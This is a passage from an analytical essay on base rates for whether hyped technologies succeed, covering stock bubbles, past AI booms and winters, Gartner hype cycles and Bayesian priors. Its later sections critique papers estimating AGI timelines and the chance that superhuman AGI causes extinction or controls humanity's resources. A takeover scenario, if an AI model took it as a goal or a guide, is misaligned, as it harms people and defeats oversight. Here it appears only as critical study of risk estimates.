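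Brush's lamps had lit the main square of Cleveland, Ohio, in 1879, but Cleveland, unlike London, had no bubble. A small circle of wealthy locals owned the shares there and seldom sold them. In London almost anyone could buy, and traders had up to two weeks to pay. The lamps were the same in both cities, and Goldfarb and Kirsch attribute the difference to how easily the public could speculate. Two cities are too few to prove this, but the comparison shows that a crash can depend on the stock market as much as on the technology.

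Goldfarb and Kirsch, two business professors, tested the idea on a larger sample. They took 58 major innovations introduced between 1850 and 1970 from earlier research on long waves of economic growth, then checked their theory on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet and keyhole surgery. They define a bubble as a boom and bust that comes with an influx of novice investors and a recognisable story about the technology's future. They found booms and busts in radio, weaker ones in television and the telephone, and no speculation in insulin, which saved the lives of children with diabetes.

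Four conditions made a bubble more likely, and none of them concerns how useful the technology is. They were uncertainty about who would profit from the technology, publicly traded companies that depended on it almost entirely, many inexperienced investors, and a story that brought investors' beliefs into line. Such a story is easier to tell about flight than about a new plastic.

This helps explain why most of the five technologies above faded without a crash of their own. AT&T was so large that a $500 million mistake hardly showed, and governments paid for Concorde and much of nuclear power, so nobody could buy shares in the Picturephone or Concorde alone. An analyst who searched for crashes to find failed technologies would miss them.

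In *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, Sorescu and colleagues (2018) tested the share prices of companies behind 51 major, successful innovations from 1825 to 2000 and found bubbles in 73% of cases. The bubbles were larger for more radical and more visible innovations. Investors who held the shares from the start of a bubble to its end tended to earn higher returns than expected.

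In contrast, Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler call bubbles "extremely rare" in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*. The findings are compatible because Goetzmann and colleagues studied the whole American market and entire industries, and counted only large booms whose gains a crash then reversed, whereas Sorescu and colleagues chose individual companies with a major innovation to sell. A single company's shares move much more than an industry's average.

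For a forecaster, the 73% is only half of what is needed. A list of major innovations leans towards successes from the start, since an innovation that came to nothing seldom gets called major. (Goldfarb and Kirsch's book does discuss the Wankel rotary engine, which most carmakers dropped, so such lists can include disappointments.) To know whether a crash is a bad sign, one also has to know how often technologies that faded had crashes. Suppose that 30 of 100 hyped technologies last and 70 fade, that 73% of the lasting ones have a crash, and that a share $x$ of the others do. The share of crashed technologies that last is then

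$$\frac{0.73 \times 30}{0.73 \times 30 + 70x}.$$

If $x$, the share of fading technologies that crash, is also 73%, the answer stays at 30%, as it was before the crash. If every fading technology crashes, the answer drops to 24%. If only 40% of them do, it rises to 44%, and a crash is a mildly good sign. Nobody has measured $x$. The history of railways, radio and the internet shows that a crash doesn't prove a technology will fade, but it can't show that a crash leaves the odds no worse.

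### Why chosen cases give no rate

Goldfarb and Kirsch use racehorses to show the problem with studying only winners. Suppose someone studied every winner of the Triple Crown of American horse racing and found that most had eaten more oats than vegetables. That would be no reason to feed a horse oats, because the losers may have eaten the same. Goldfarb and Kirsch avoided this mistake in their study of bubbles by including innovations that had no bubble. They weren't asking which technologies fade, and their sample of major innovations can't answer that question.

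A historian's explanation of why one technology failed may not hold generally, and only a comparison with technologies that succeeded can show whether it does. High cost is a plausible explanation for Concorde's failure, but the railways of the 1840s also cost investors a fortune and carried on. An accident plausibly explains the end of the airship, yet aeroplanes stayed in use despite many crashes.

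The five cases also can't be used to estimate a success rate, because they were chosen to illustrate five different ways of falling short. On a generous reading, nuclear power and gene therapy have reached lasting use and the other three have not, a rate of 40%. This matches Raskino's estimate of the share of innovations that reach Gartner's plateau, but only by coincidence. Replacing the airship with the electric car would raise the rate to 60%, and replacing gene therapy with the moving walkway would lower it to 20%.

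The failures people remember also tend to be large and expensive, and they often involve something easy to picture, such as a fire or a famous aeroplane. Governments paid for many of them. Edgerton warns that such cases have persuaded many people that states have terrible judgement about technology and that markets do better, when the cost of many small private decisions is harder to add up. Private companies are paying for most of AI, so a collection of government projects may be a poor reference class for it.

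Historians could calculate a base rate if they chose their cases by a rule, such as every invention that a popular science magazine featured in 1950, and wrote a short history of each in the same format. Most of these histories would be dull, which may be one reason historians prefer to write about technologies like the airship.

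## Is AI one entry in the count or many?

Anyone who chooses cases by a rule also has to decide where one case ends and the next begins. This is unusually hard for AI, which has gone through several methods and several booms in seventy years. Counted as a single technology, AI is one success, since it attracted large promises in the 1960s and the 1980s and faded both times, but then came back and spread across most industries. If each method and product is counted separately, the entries are mostly disappointments, with one very large success at the end.

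### What promoters of AI expected

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, thought machines might be translating in important fields within five years, perhaps three. In 1966 a committee advising the US government concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. Most of the funding soon ended.

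In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. Weizenbaum made no large claims for it, but the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues wrote that a computer system could treat several hundred patients an hour. No such system followed, because programs like ELIZA matched key words without understanding them. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. By the mid-1970s the American and British governments had cut their support for AI research, and the field was in its first "winter", a period when funding and interest shrink after promises go unmet.

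Expert systems brought that winter to an end. Digital Equipment Corporation used one to work out which parts each customer's computer order needed, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Other companies hoped to capture the knowledge of doctors and engineers in the same way. But specialists found it hard to express what they knew as rules, and every new rule could conflict with the thousands already in the system.

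Several firms sold Lisp machines, computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language most American AI researchers used. Around 1987, cheaper general-purpose computers matched their performance, and the market collapsed. Symbolics, the best-known maker, filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

Japan's government started the Fifth Generation project in 1982. It planned to spend ten years building computers that reasoned from logical rules on many processors at once and could eventually converse, translate and interpret pictures. The project cost about $400 million and produced working parallel computers, but hardly anyone outside research wanted them. By the time it ended, the field was in its second AI winter.

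### A boom missing from the histories

In most histories, that winter lasts until about 2010. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, argue that these histories leave out a boom. In 2001 James Hendler, Ora Lassila and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, proposed a "semantic web". Websites would label their contents in a form computers could reason about. Software agents, which are programs that act for a user, would use the labels to schedule meetings or make purchases.

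Pitkäranta and Hyvönen collected 16 published illustrations of AI's history and redrew them on one scale, from −10 for the coldest winter to +10 for the hottest summer. None showed the semantic web or software agents as a boom. (Every illustration gets a +10 and a −10 on this scale, however mild its swings, so the scale is better for comparing the dates of booms than their sizes.)

The size of the missing boom is less certain. A Google Scholar search for the semantic web returned 3.41 million results, almost half as many as a search for artificial intelligence. But such searches also pick up works that barely mention the subject. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen got 5.94 million results for software agents this way, but only about 85,000 since 1970 when they searched separately for the exact phrase in five-year periods. They warn that the numbers are only indicative. Their chart of English-language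 books is better evidence. It shows use of "semantic web" rising after 2001, peaking between 2005 and 2010, and then declining.

The semantic web's logical languages were complicated, and they clashed with the way ordinary databases work. If a hotel's database has no booking for a room, the hotel's software treats the room as free. Under the semantic web's rules, the room's status would be unknown, because a booking might be recorded somewhere else. Software agents also couldn't read ordinary text well enough to manage without labels. The idea survives in knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts about people, places and things. Google uses them for the information panels beside its search results.

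Lassila later suggested that researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" during the AI winters because of its bad reputation. If so, a count that includes only projects sold as AI would be biased, because it would miss technologies developed in those years, including failures such as the semantic web and successes such as spam filters.

Deep learning grew out of neural networks, an idea that had already disappointed people more than once. In 1958 newspapers made extravagant claims for the perceptron, an early neural network, and in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that its simplest form could not learn certain basic patterns. Geoffrey Hinton and others kept working on neural networks, and according to Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, they too avoided the name in the early 1980s. In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15%, against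 26% for the runner-up. Deep learning then became the main method for translation and speech recognition, and today's chatbots are built on it.

### The rate under three divisions

The table shows whether each of seven entries meets the same two rules applied to the technologies at the top of Gartner's charts. The lenient rule requires ordinary use in 2026, and the strict rule requires a broad economic effect.

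| Entry | Main period of hype | Lenient | Strict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based machine translation | 1954–1966 | No | No | Systems that learn from examples replaced it |
| Scripted chatbots | From 1966 | Yes | No | Companies still use them for routine enquiries |
| Expert systems | 1980s | Yes | No | Useful in niches such as tax software |
| Lisp machines | 1980s | No | No | Lost to cheaper general-purpose computers |
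| Fifth Generation computers | 1982–1992 | No | No | Few users outside research |
| Semantic web and its agents | 2001–2010 | Yes | No | The labels help search engines, but the agents never caught on |
| Deep learning | From 2012 | Yes | Yes | In use across most industries |

These entries fall into four waves, from the 1950s and 1960s, the 1980s, the 2000s, and 2012 onwards. If a wave succeeds whenever at least one of its entries does, the three divisions give these results:

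| Division | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| One field | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Successive waves | 4 of 4 (100%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Separate methods and products | 4 of 7 (57%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |

The strict rate falls from 100% to 14% though the facts stay the same. Omitting the semantic web, as the usual histories do, would raise the rate for waves from 25% to 33%. Counting the neural networks of 1958 and the late 1980s as separate failures would lower the rate for methods to 1 in 9, or 11%.

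The high and low rates don't contradict each other. If each method has a probability $p$ of having a broad economic effect, and a field tries $k$ methods independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p$ at 1 in 7, a field that tries seven methods has a 66% chance of at least one success, and a field that tries twenty has a 95% chance. An investor choosing a single method in 1985 needed the 1 in 7 figure, while someone who wanted to know whether AI would ever matter needed the chance that at least one method would succeed, even if that took a long time.

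But a forecaster who treats AI as one field must treat the other technologies in the count the same way. If AI counts as one technology across seventy years and a change of method, then electric cars and video calls should each count as one technology that succeeded late. Comparing the whole of AI with the Picturephone, a single product from a single company, would be unfair.

Deep learning is the only strict success under any of the divisions, and like machine learning earlier, it can't count as a precedent for today's AI. Without it, there are no strict successes among the 6 methods or the 3 waves, and treating AI as one field leaves no cases. Zero out of 6 is not strong evidence that AI methods succeed less often than other heavily hyped technologies. Leaving out machine learning, the strict success rate for the most hyped technologies on Gartner's charts was 31%, and at that rate, six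 cases would produce no successes about 11% of the time.

The six failures also weren't independent. Machine translation, chatbots, expert systems and the semantic web all relied on people to write down what the computer needed to know, and the Lisp machines and the Fifth Generation computers were largely meant to run such programs. So the six are closer to one repeated failure than to six separate ones. Counting by underlying approach would give two entries, hand-written knowledge and learning from examples, and a strict success rate of 1 in 2.

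### Gartner's AI entries from 2023 to 2026

Gartner's analysts have to make the same choice every year. BigDATAwire's *AI Agents Debut Atop Gartner 2025 Hype Cycle for Emerging Tech* (2025) notes that Gartner put generative AI on its emerging-technology chart in 2020 but left it off in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. It returned in 2023, and its position has changed every year or two since.

| Year | Generative AI | Agents |
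|---|---|---|
| 2023 | At the peak | Not yet on the emerging-technology chart |
| 2024 | Past the peak and entering the trough | "Autonomous agents" and "multiagent systems" join the emerging-technology chart |
| 2025 | In the trough on the AI chart and gone from the emerging-technology chart | "AI agents" replaces both entries, at or just below the peak |
| 2026 | In the trough | "Agentic AI" at the peak of its own chart, which also lists multiagent systems |

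Gartner expected generative AI, then at its 2023 peak, to bring transformational benefits within two to five years, according to APMdigest's *Emergent AI Will Have a Profound Impact on Business and Society*. Generative AI's 2024 position comes from the undated Gartner talk, which seems to be from that year, and BigDATAwire (2025) reported its fall into the trough. Gartner (2025) put AI agents at the peak of its AI chart in August 2025. A month later they were just short of the peak on the emerging-technology chart, according to BigDATAwire.

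Gartner's statements place generative AI in the trough in 2026. In January, Gartner (2026) predicted that AI would be in the trough throughout the year and forecast a 44% rise in AI spending. CIO Dive reported that John-David Lovelock, the analyst behind the forecast, made the same prediction about generative AI specifically. In April, Gartner's *IT Spending in 2026* (2026) described generative AI as still moving through the trough. Gartner's public summary of the 2026 AI chart, published in October, does not give generative AI's position.

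Gartner also publishes a chart of 30 generative AI technologies. Hwang, a reporter at Digital Today, relayed an account of the 2026 edition in which applications such as coding assistants were already on the Slope of Enlightenment, although none of the 30 had reached the plateau. So in one year Gartner had AI as a whole in the trough, agentic AI at the peak and some generative AI applications on the way up, which means that AI's place on the hype cycle depends on what is counted as AI.

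Computer vision, software that interprets images, probably left the AI chart as a success. The analyst in the Gartner talk called it mature and put it on the plateau, and it is missing from the June 2025 entries in a Chinese-language Gartner brochure. Knowledge graphs, which grew partly out of the semantic web, were also reaching the plateau at the time of the talk. Counting by method could therefore add two successes, at least under the lenient rule. But today's computer vision runs mostly on deep learning, so listing computer vision and deep learning separately would count much of the same success twice.

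"AI agents" was a single entry in 2025, but by April 2026 Gartner had a chart of nearly 30 entries for agentic AI alone, including agent marketplaces and agentic browsers. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* describes agentic AI as an ecosystem rather than a single technology category. If by 2046 companies use five of 30 such technologies every day and have forgotten the rest, the success rate by entry would be 17%, yet most people would say that agents had succeeded.

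Counting each AI project separately would produce even more failures. Gartner expects companies to cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. In a brochure, it predicts that over 70% will fail by 2029 and blames "agent washing", in which sellers relabel older automation tools as agents. If Gartner is right, many of the failures will involve products that were never agents and should not count against the technology.

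### Overpromising or starting too early

AI's earlier failures could mean that people in the field habitually promise too much, or that the goals were reasonable but the means to reach them did not exist yet. The forecast depends on which explanation is right, because a habit of overpromising would probably continue whatever the method, while missing means stop being an obstacle once someone supplies them.

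Software agents are good evidence of overpromising. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen quote a 1996 article in which Hyacinth Nwana warned that an information-based company might be committing "commercial hara-kiri" if it failed to invest in agents. Three years later, Nwana and a co-author conceded that the assumptions had been too high. In December 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted that business applications would "collapse" in the era of agents. His confidence shouldn't count for much, since Nwana's was no guide to whether agents were ready in 1996.

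Translation and conversation are good evidence that earlier projects lacked the means to reach their goals. Dostert's goal was sound, but no team could write enough rules to cover a language. Machine translation became an everyday tool once computers could learn from very large collections of text. ELIZA's successors can now hold a conversation on almost any subject. The semantic web's agents needed millions of website owners to label their pages consistently, but a language model can read the pages as they are. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen similarly argue that past inflated expectations about agents prove nothing about the future, and that the infrastructure has improved a lot since the 1990s.

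This explanation can be used to excuse any failure. In 1985, someone could have said that AI researchers in the 1960s had lacked the means to succeed and that expert systems now supplied them. Saying "the technology wasn't ready" is therefore too vague to be useful. A useful explanation specifies which means were missing and what will change when they arrive, as in "Computers will translate well once they can learn from enough examples."

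Agents are a good test because they failed before and their outcome is still open. If the main obstacle was that computers couldn't read ordinary web pages, agents should now be able to run the errands that Berners-Lee and colleagues described, without special labels on the pages. If in ten years people still won't let an agent spend their money, then there were other obstacles that the promoters of 2001 overlooked.

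Forecasts about the current wave suggest that both explanations may be partly right. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists a decade later, so he overestimated how quickly AI would change the profession. But in 2021 paid forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve at a task. They expected the best system to score about 13% on a test of competition mathematics by mid-2022, and it scored 50%. Two examples can't establish a pattern, but these would fit Wise's finding that people predict a technology better than its effects.

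A proper test would collect dated promises from each wave of AI and from other fields at a similar stage, and score claims about abilities separately from claims about effects. If promises made since 2012 come true no more often than those of the 1980s, overpromising is the better explanation. If claims about abilities now come true much more often but claims about effects do not, AI has probably gained the means it lacked, but its promoters still overpromise. Other fields need to be included because promoters of gene therapy and nuclear power also promised too much, and the base rate already reflects any fault that AI shares with every hyped technology.

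## Turning the counts into a starting probability

The simplest estimate of the next hyped technology's chance of success is $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of technologies in the forecaster's chosen group and $k$ is the number that succeeded. This works badly for short lists, especially when nothing on the list succeeded. None of the 13 technologies that topped Gartner's charts transformed society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but that does not show that the next one has no chance. No later evidence could raise an estimate of exactly 0%.

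### Adding one imaginary case

Statisticians avoid this problem by starting with a prior, which spreads belief over all the possible success rates before anyone looks at the count. A common choice is the Beta distribution, which gives each possible rate $p$ a weight proportional to

$$p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}.$$

Setting $a$ and $b$ to 0.5 gives the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which statisticians also call the Jeffreys prior. Its weights form a U shape, with more belief near 0% and 100% than in the middle, and they average 50%. Each success in the count then adds 1 to $a$, and each failure adds 1 to $b$. The average of the updated distribution is $a/(a+b)$, so after $k$ successes in $n$ cases the estimate is

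$$\frac{k+0.5}{n+1}.$$

This has the same effect as adding one imaginary case that half succeeded. That case has a fourteenth of the weight in a list of 13 technologies and almost none in a list of 200.

| Count | Simple share | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 13: Gartner's top technologies, broad economic effect | 30.8% | 32.1% | 33.3% |
| 0 of 13: the same technologies, society-wide transformation | 0% | 3.6% | 6.7% |
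| 5 of 101: medical promises that led to a licence | 5.0% | 5.4% | 5.8% |
| 0 of 200: an invented list | 0% | 0.25% | 0.5% |

The last column uses a flat prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely and gives $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Where there were a few successes, the choice of prior barely matters. Where there were none, switching to the flat prior roughly doubles the estimate, because the only successes in the calculation are the imaginary ones the prior adds. The 3.6% estimate is therefore uncertain. After 0 successes in 13 cases, the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior still leaves a 5% chance that the true rate is above 13%.

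The formula also treats the new case as a random draw from the same group as the old ones, so changing the prior can't correct for a badly chosen group.

### Inventions that looked transformative in advance

Zach Freitas-Groff applied this formula to the history of technology in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023). The paper is about superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that would outdo people at nearly any intellectual task. Freitas-Groff considers how likely such an AI is to cause human extinction and how much of humanity's resources it would end up controlling. Open Philanthropy gave the paper a second prize of $37,500 in a contest for essays on AI.

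Freitas-Groff examined several reference classes, including governments and corporations, product defects, past inventions, and species that became much more capable than their neighbours. For the inventions, Freitas-Groff started with Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. An invention counted as a success only if it changed the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution or the invention of writing did, the highest of the three levels.

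The chance that an invention proves transformative within fifty years depends on which inventions go into the denominator. It is 1.25% for all inventions on the timeline and 17.8% for only those that might plausibly have looked transformative beforehand.

Running the formula backwards gives the counts behind these estimates. Five transformations among about 439 inventions give 5.5/440, or 1.25%, and five among about 30 give 17.8%. The paper's upper bounds for the two groups, 5.1% and 53.7%, fit the same counts.

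The smaller denominator is about 29.9, which isn't a whole number, so it can't be a count of listed inventions. Freitas-Groff mentions counting the share of today's emerging technologies that could plausibly change the world. Applying a share of about 6.8% to 439 inventions gives 29.9, and the paper's ten-year figures imply the same share. The smaller group is therefore probably an estimate of how many past inventions would have looked promising, and its members can't be checked individually.

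The chance that a promising invention transforms the world is 19.5% within ten years but 17.8% within fifty. That is impossible for any single invention, since whatever happens within ten years also happens within fifty. The fifty-year figure probably leaves out inventions less than fifty years old. The counts fit this explanation, because the ten-year estimates imply six transformations among about 32 promising inventions, so one of the successes must have been recent. Neither figure measures how fast transformation happens.

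Freitas-Groff combined the two fifty-year estimates into a weighted mean of 13.67%. This implies that the smaller group got three times the weight of the larger one:

$$0.75 \times 17.8\% + 0.25 \times 1.25\% \approx 13.7\%.$$

The weights and the kind of average are both matters of judgement. The paper also reports a geometric mean with the same weights, which is 9.17%.

With so few successes, reclassifying two or three inventions changes the results a lot.

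| Inventions counted as transformative | Among about 30 promising ones | Among about 439 | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 3 | 11.3% | 0.8% | 9% |
| 5, as in the paper | 17.8% | 1.25% | 14% |
| 7 | 24.3% | 1.7% | 19% |
| 8 | 27.5% | 1.9% | 21% |

Reasonable people could easily disagree by that much. One might count electricity and the computer as separate transformations, while another might count neither, treating both as later stages of the Industrial Revolution.

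The 17.8% may also be too high, because its numerator seems to include all five transformations, while its denominator includes only inventions that looked promising in advance. We don't know whether all five looked promising when they were new, and it's especially hard to tell with writing. If two of them seemed unremarkable, they should be left out of the numerator, and the estimate falls to about 11%.

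None of the inventions caused extinction, so the extinction estimates depend on how finely one divides the inventions and, as Freitas-Groff concedes, heavily on the prior. When Freitas-Groff grouped inventions that might have seemed to threaten extinction into broad categories, the fifty-year estimate was 5%, which implies nine categories. Counting the inventions one by one lowered it to 0.6%, which implies 81. Choosing how to divide the inventions poses the same difficulty as deciding whether AI is one entry or many.

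Freitas-Groff is more confident in the transformation estimates, calling them fairly informative and perhaps a little low for superhuman AGI. The paper then averages the 13.67% with other estimates of the share of resources AGI might control, including about 6% from newly capable species and 20% from governments and corporations. But Freitas-Groff acknowledges that a one-in-seven chance of transforming the world is different from controlling a seventh of it. The invention figures are more useful by themselves than in that average.

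### When AI will be built

In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Tom Davidson (2021) had earlier used related mathematics for a different question, when somebody will develop AGI, which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The priors are "semi-informative" because they draw on how similar research efforts have fared but ignore the details of how AGI might work.

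Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*, a guide to the report, explains that the model treats each calendar year as one attempt with the same unknown chance of success. The field of AI is usually dated to 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 failed attempts. Let $f$ be the chance that a forecaster would have given the very first year, and $F$ the number of failed years so far. In the simplest version of the model, the chance of success within the next $N$ years is

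$$\frac{N}{1/f + F + N - 1}.$$

The flat prior corresponds to an $f$ of one half. In 1956 it would have implied a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 98% chance within fifty years. Those probabilities were unreasonably high for a machine that researchers had barely begun to design, so Davidson looked for a more sensible $f$ in the record of comparable goals.

The report gives the most weight to a reference class of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build and that many experts consider possible within decades. Because such fields have often succeeded, Open Philanthropy's summary of the report favours a chance of at least 5% that AGI would arrive in the first fifty years of effort. This corresponds to an $f$ of about 1 in 950 in the formula. Given that AGI had not arrived by 2020, that value implies a 1.6% chance by 2036 and a 7.3% chance by 2100,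 in line with the summary's "at least" 1% and 7%.

After weighing other reference classes as well, Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* gives a central estimate of 20% for 2100, with a range from 5% to 35%, according to an abstract. The choice of $f$ accounts for much of that range. In an online discussion of the report, someone who seems to be Davidson wrote that it was hard to find reference classes that would support an $f$ above 1 in 50. In the simple model, an $f$ of 1 in 50 gives 41% by 2100.

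The evidence behind the 5% is thin for the purpose of counting failures. The report argues from impressive scientific successes that the chance can't be tiny, so the 5% isn't a success rate. Ideally, someone would have listed the ambitious goals that scientists set in each field and checked how many were reached. The successes reasonably support a lower bound, but using them to set a base rate would have the same flaw as the comparison with steam, electricity and the internet, because failed research programmes are missing from the denominator.

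A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Epoch AI's guide as posted on the forum LessWrong, raised the more basic objection that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial". A year of AI research in 1956, with a handful of people and hardly any computing power, was a much smaller attempt than a year in 2020. The report partly addresses this by also measuring attempts in research effort and computing power. Because both have grown quickly, these measures raise the estimated probability of early AGI.

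None of these figures is a probability that AI will transform society. To get from one to the other, a forecaster would need

$$P(T) = P(A)\,P(T \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,P(T \mid \text{not } A),$$

where $A$ means that someone builds AGI in the period and $T$ means that AI transforms society. Davidson estimates only $P(A)$. Someone who believes that AGI would almost certainly transform society could treat $P(A)$ as close to a minimum for $P(T)$. Someone who expects laws, costs or distrust to limit its use could not. AI might also transform society without matching people at every task, as steam engines did without being able to do most of the things a horse could.

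### The rates side by side

The table applies the Beta(0.5, 0.5) formula wherever there is a count. As before, the first two levels leave out deep learning and machine learning.

| Group counted | Test of success | Count | Starting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary use or adoption** | | | |
| Gartner's most hyped technology of each year | In ordinary use in 2026 | 12 of 13 | 89% |
| All innovations Gartner tracks | Reached the plateau | Raskino's estimate | 40% |
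| Claims about promising cancer treatments | Adopted by doctors | 12 of 70 | 18% |
| Promises in basic medical research | In extensive use | 1 of 101 | 1.5% |
| **Broad economic effect** | | | |
| Gartner's most hyped technology of each year | Changed many industries | 4 of 13 | 32% |
| Earlier AI methods and products | Changed many industries | 0 of 6 | 7% |
| **Society-wide transformation** | | | |
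| Inventions that looked promising in advance | On a par with the Industrial Revolution | 5 of about 30 | 18% |
| Gartner's most hyped technology of each year | On a par with the Industrial Revolution | 0 of 13 | 3.6% |
| All inventions on Wikipedia's timeline | On a par with the Industrial Revolution | 5 of about 439 | 1.25% |

The estimates run from about 1% to 89%, depending mostly on the level of success being tested and the group of technologies being counted. Gartner's 13 technologies appear at all three levels, and their estimate falls from 89% to 32% to 3.6%, a factor of 25, only because the test gets harder. Changing the group while keeping the level the same has a similarly large effect. For ordinary use, the estimate runs from 1.5% for laboratory discoveries to 89% for technologies that companies could already buy, a factor of about 60. For society-wide transformation, the highest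 estimate is 14 times the lowest.

Statistical refinements matter much less in most rows. For the 4 of 13 with a broad economic effect, switching to a flat prior moves the estimate by about one percentage point, and sampling error spans roughly a factor of four. Sampling error matters about as much as the other two choices when successes are very rare, as with the single medical promise that reached extensive use. A larger sample would reduce that error, but it would not show whether medical promises are a good comparison for AI.

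The 32% is the most relevant figure for a claim that AI will change many industries, because it comes from heavily hyped technologies, most of which were software that companies could already try. It is less clear which figure suits a claim about a second Industrial Revolution. The 3.6% comes from a better comparison group, but most of those technologies have had less than twenty years to have an effect. The 18% comes from inventions that have had more time, but someone had to decide long afterwards which ones had looked promising.

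### Trading reference classes

People who disagree about AI can keep proposing new groups to compare it with indefinitely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this "reference class tennis" in his 2010 essay *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. The dispute was about whether a self-improving AI could become enormously more capable. One blogger had grouped the idea with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson compared it to four earlier accelerations of growth: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Farming populations doubled about every 860 years and the industrial economy every 15, and extrapolating from this pattern, the next doubling time would be a week or two. Yudkowsky proposed a class with only two members, the origin of life and the arrival of human design.

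Yudkowsky pointed out that whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their reference class and not the others. People had already argued about this in a 2005 mailing-list exchange, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. One participant suggested collecting predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and checking how many came true. Another replied that if the reference class isn't immediately obvious, you can't make one up and call the result an outside view, meaning a forecast based on similar past cases.

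Freitas-Groff finds this objection informative but not very damaging. Some classes are more plausible than others, and listing them shows what a high or low estimate depends on. In the extinction part of the paper, for example, the only kind of comparison that gives a probability well above the low double digits is with large animals, such as mammoths, that died out after humans arrived. Anyone whose estimate is that high has to explain why AI would affect people the way people affected those animals.

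A base rate also needs a denominator that includes failures. Hanson's four accelerations and Yudkowsky's two events are all successes, so they can't supply a base rate, though they may show what a transformation looks like when it comes. The class of beliefs in a new world does include failures, but it needs a rule for which beliefs count. If it includes 18th-century steam enthusiasts as well as prophets of the apocalypse, its success rate is no longer zero.

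That still leaves several reasonable groups, and there is no formula for choosing between them. But the counts in the table all put the chance of society-wide transformation between 1% and 18%, and classifying three more inventions as transformative would raise the top of that range to about 27%. Someone who thinks the chance is 70%, or 0.1%, can't justify that by choosing a different row, and needs an argument about AI itself.

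### Closing the discussion

Yudkowsky's main complaint was that people invoke the outside view to stop others from giving such arguments. The evidence for the outside view comes from cases like homework. Japanese students expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. They told researchers they had finished earlier essays one day before the deadline too, so their record predicted the result better than their plans did. A forecaster can fairly ignore a student's reasons for thinking that this essay will be different.

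Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. Self-improving AI differs from farming far more than one essay differs from the next, so success with essays doesn't justify ignoring the details of AI. The same applies to the counts here, because cloud computing, 3D printing and the Internet of Things resemble one another only loosely, and AI may resemble them even less.

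Hanson replied in the comments on the essay that warning people about a type of argument that tends to be weak is different from ending the conversation, and that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson didn't usually try to end it. Freitas-Groff similarly treats reference classes as the start of a discussion, citing psychologist Philip Tetlock and journalist Dan Gardner's finding that the best forecasters typically begin with a base rate and then adjust it. On this view, the objection applies to using a base rate to end the discussion, and the 32% is a reason to ask what makes AI different from the nine technologies that fell short.

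The essay *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) also warns that people often use the good reputation of reference-class forecasting to justify weaker methods, such as averaging several estimates with intuitively chosen weights, which the forecasting research did not test. Freitas-Groff's 13.67% is such an average. The research gives no particular support to its three-to-one weights, and the two estimates are more informative when reported separately.

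### Hindsight in the labels

Anyone choosing in 2023 which inventions had "looked transformative in advance" already knew how they turned out. Failed inventions now look like obvious failures, so the person choosing may leave some out, which makes the denominator too small and the success rate too high.

The source list may make this worse. A copy of the current list, Surf Wiki's *Timeline of historic inventions*, includes only inventions whose effect on history was profound, global and enduring. A technology like the Picturephone would not qualify. If the same rule applied in 2023, even the larger group of 439 contained only inventions that had succeeded, so the 1.25% is not the success rate of inventions in general.

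Estimating the number of promising inventions from today's emerging technologies partly answers the objection, because nobody yet knows which of those will succeed. But the resulting share, 6.8%, has to be applied to a complete list of past inventions. If the timeline included only a third of the inventions that belonged on it, the full list would have about 1,317 entries. About 90 of those would count as promising, and with five transformations the estimate would fall from 17.8% to 6%.

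The third is a guess, but the correction can only lower the figure, and it brings it closer to the 3.6% from Gartner's charts. A reasonable single starting probability that a heavily hyped technology will transform society is about 5%, but any conclusion about AI that relies on it should also be tested with 1% and 18%.

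## How far evidence about AI should move that probability

The 5% starting probability describes heavily hyped technologies in general, but there is now evidence about AI specifically. More than a billion people use it, companies pay for it, and it can do things that no earlier technology could. Each of these facts should move the estimate, though often by less than people on either side think.

### Updating by odds

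The arithmetic is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Let $T$ be the claim that AI will transform society and $E$ a piece of evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, then gives

$$\frac{P(T \mid E)}{P(\text{not } T \mid E)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(E \mid \text{not } T)}.$$

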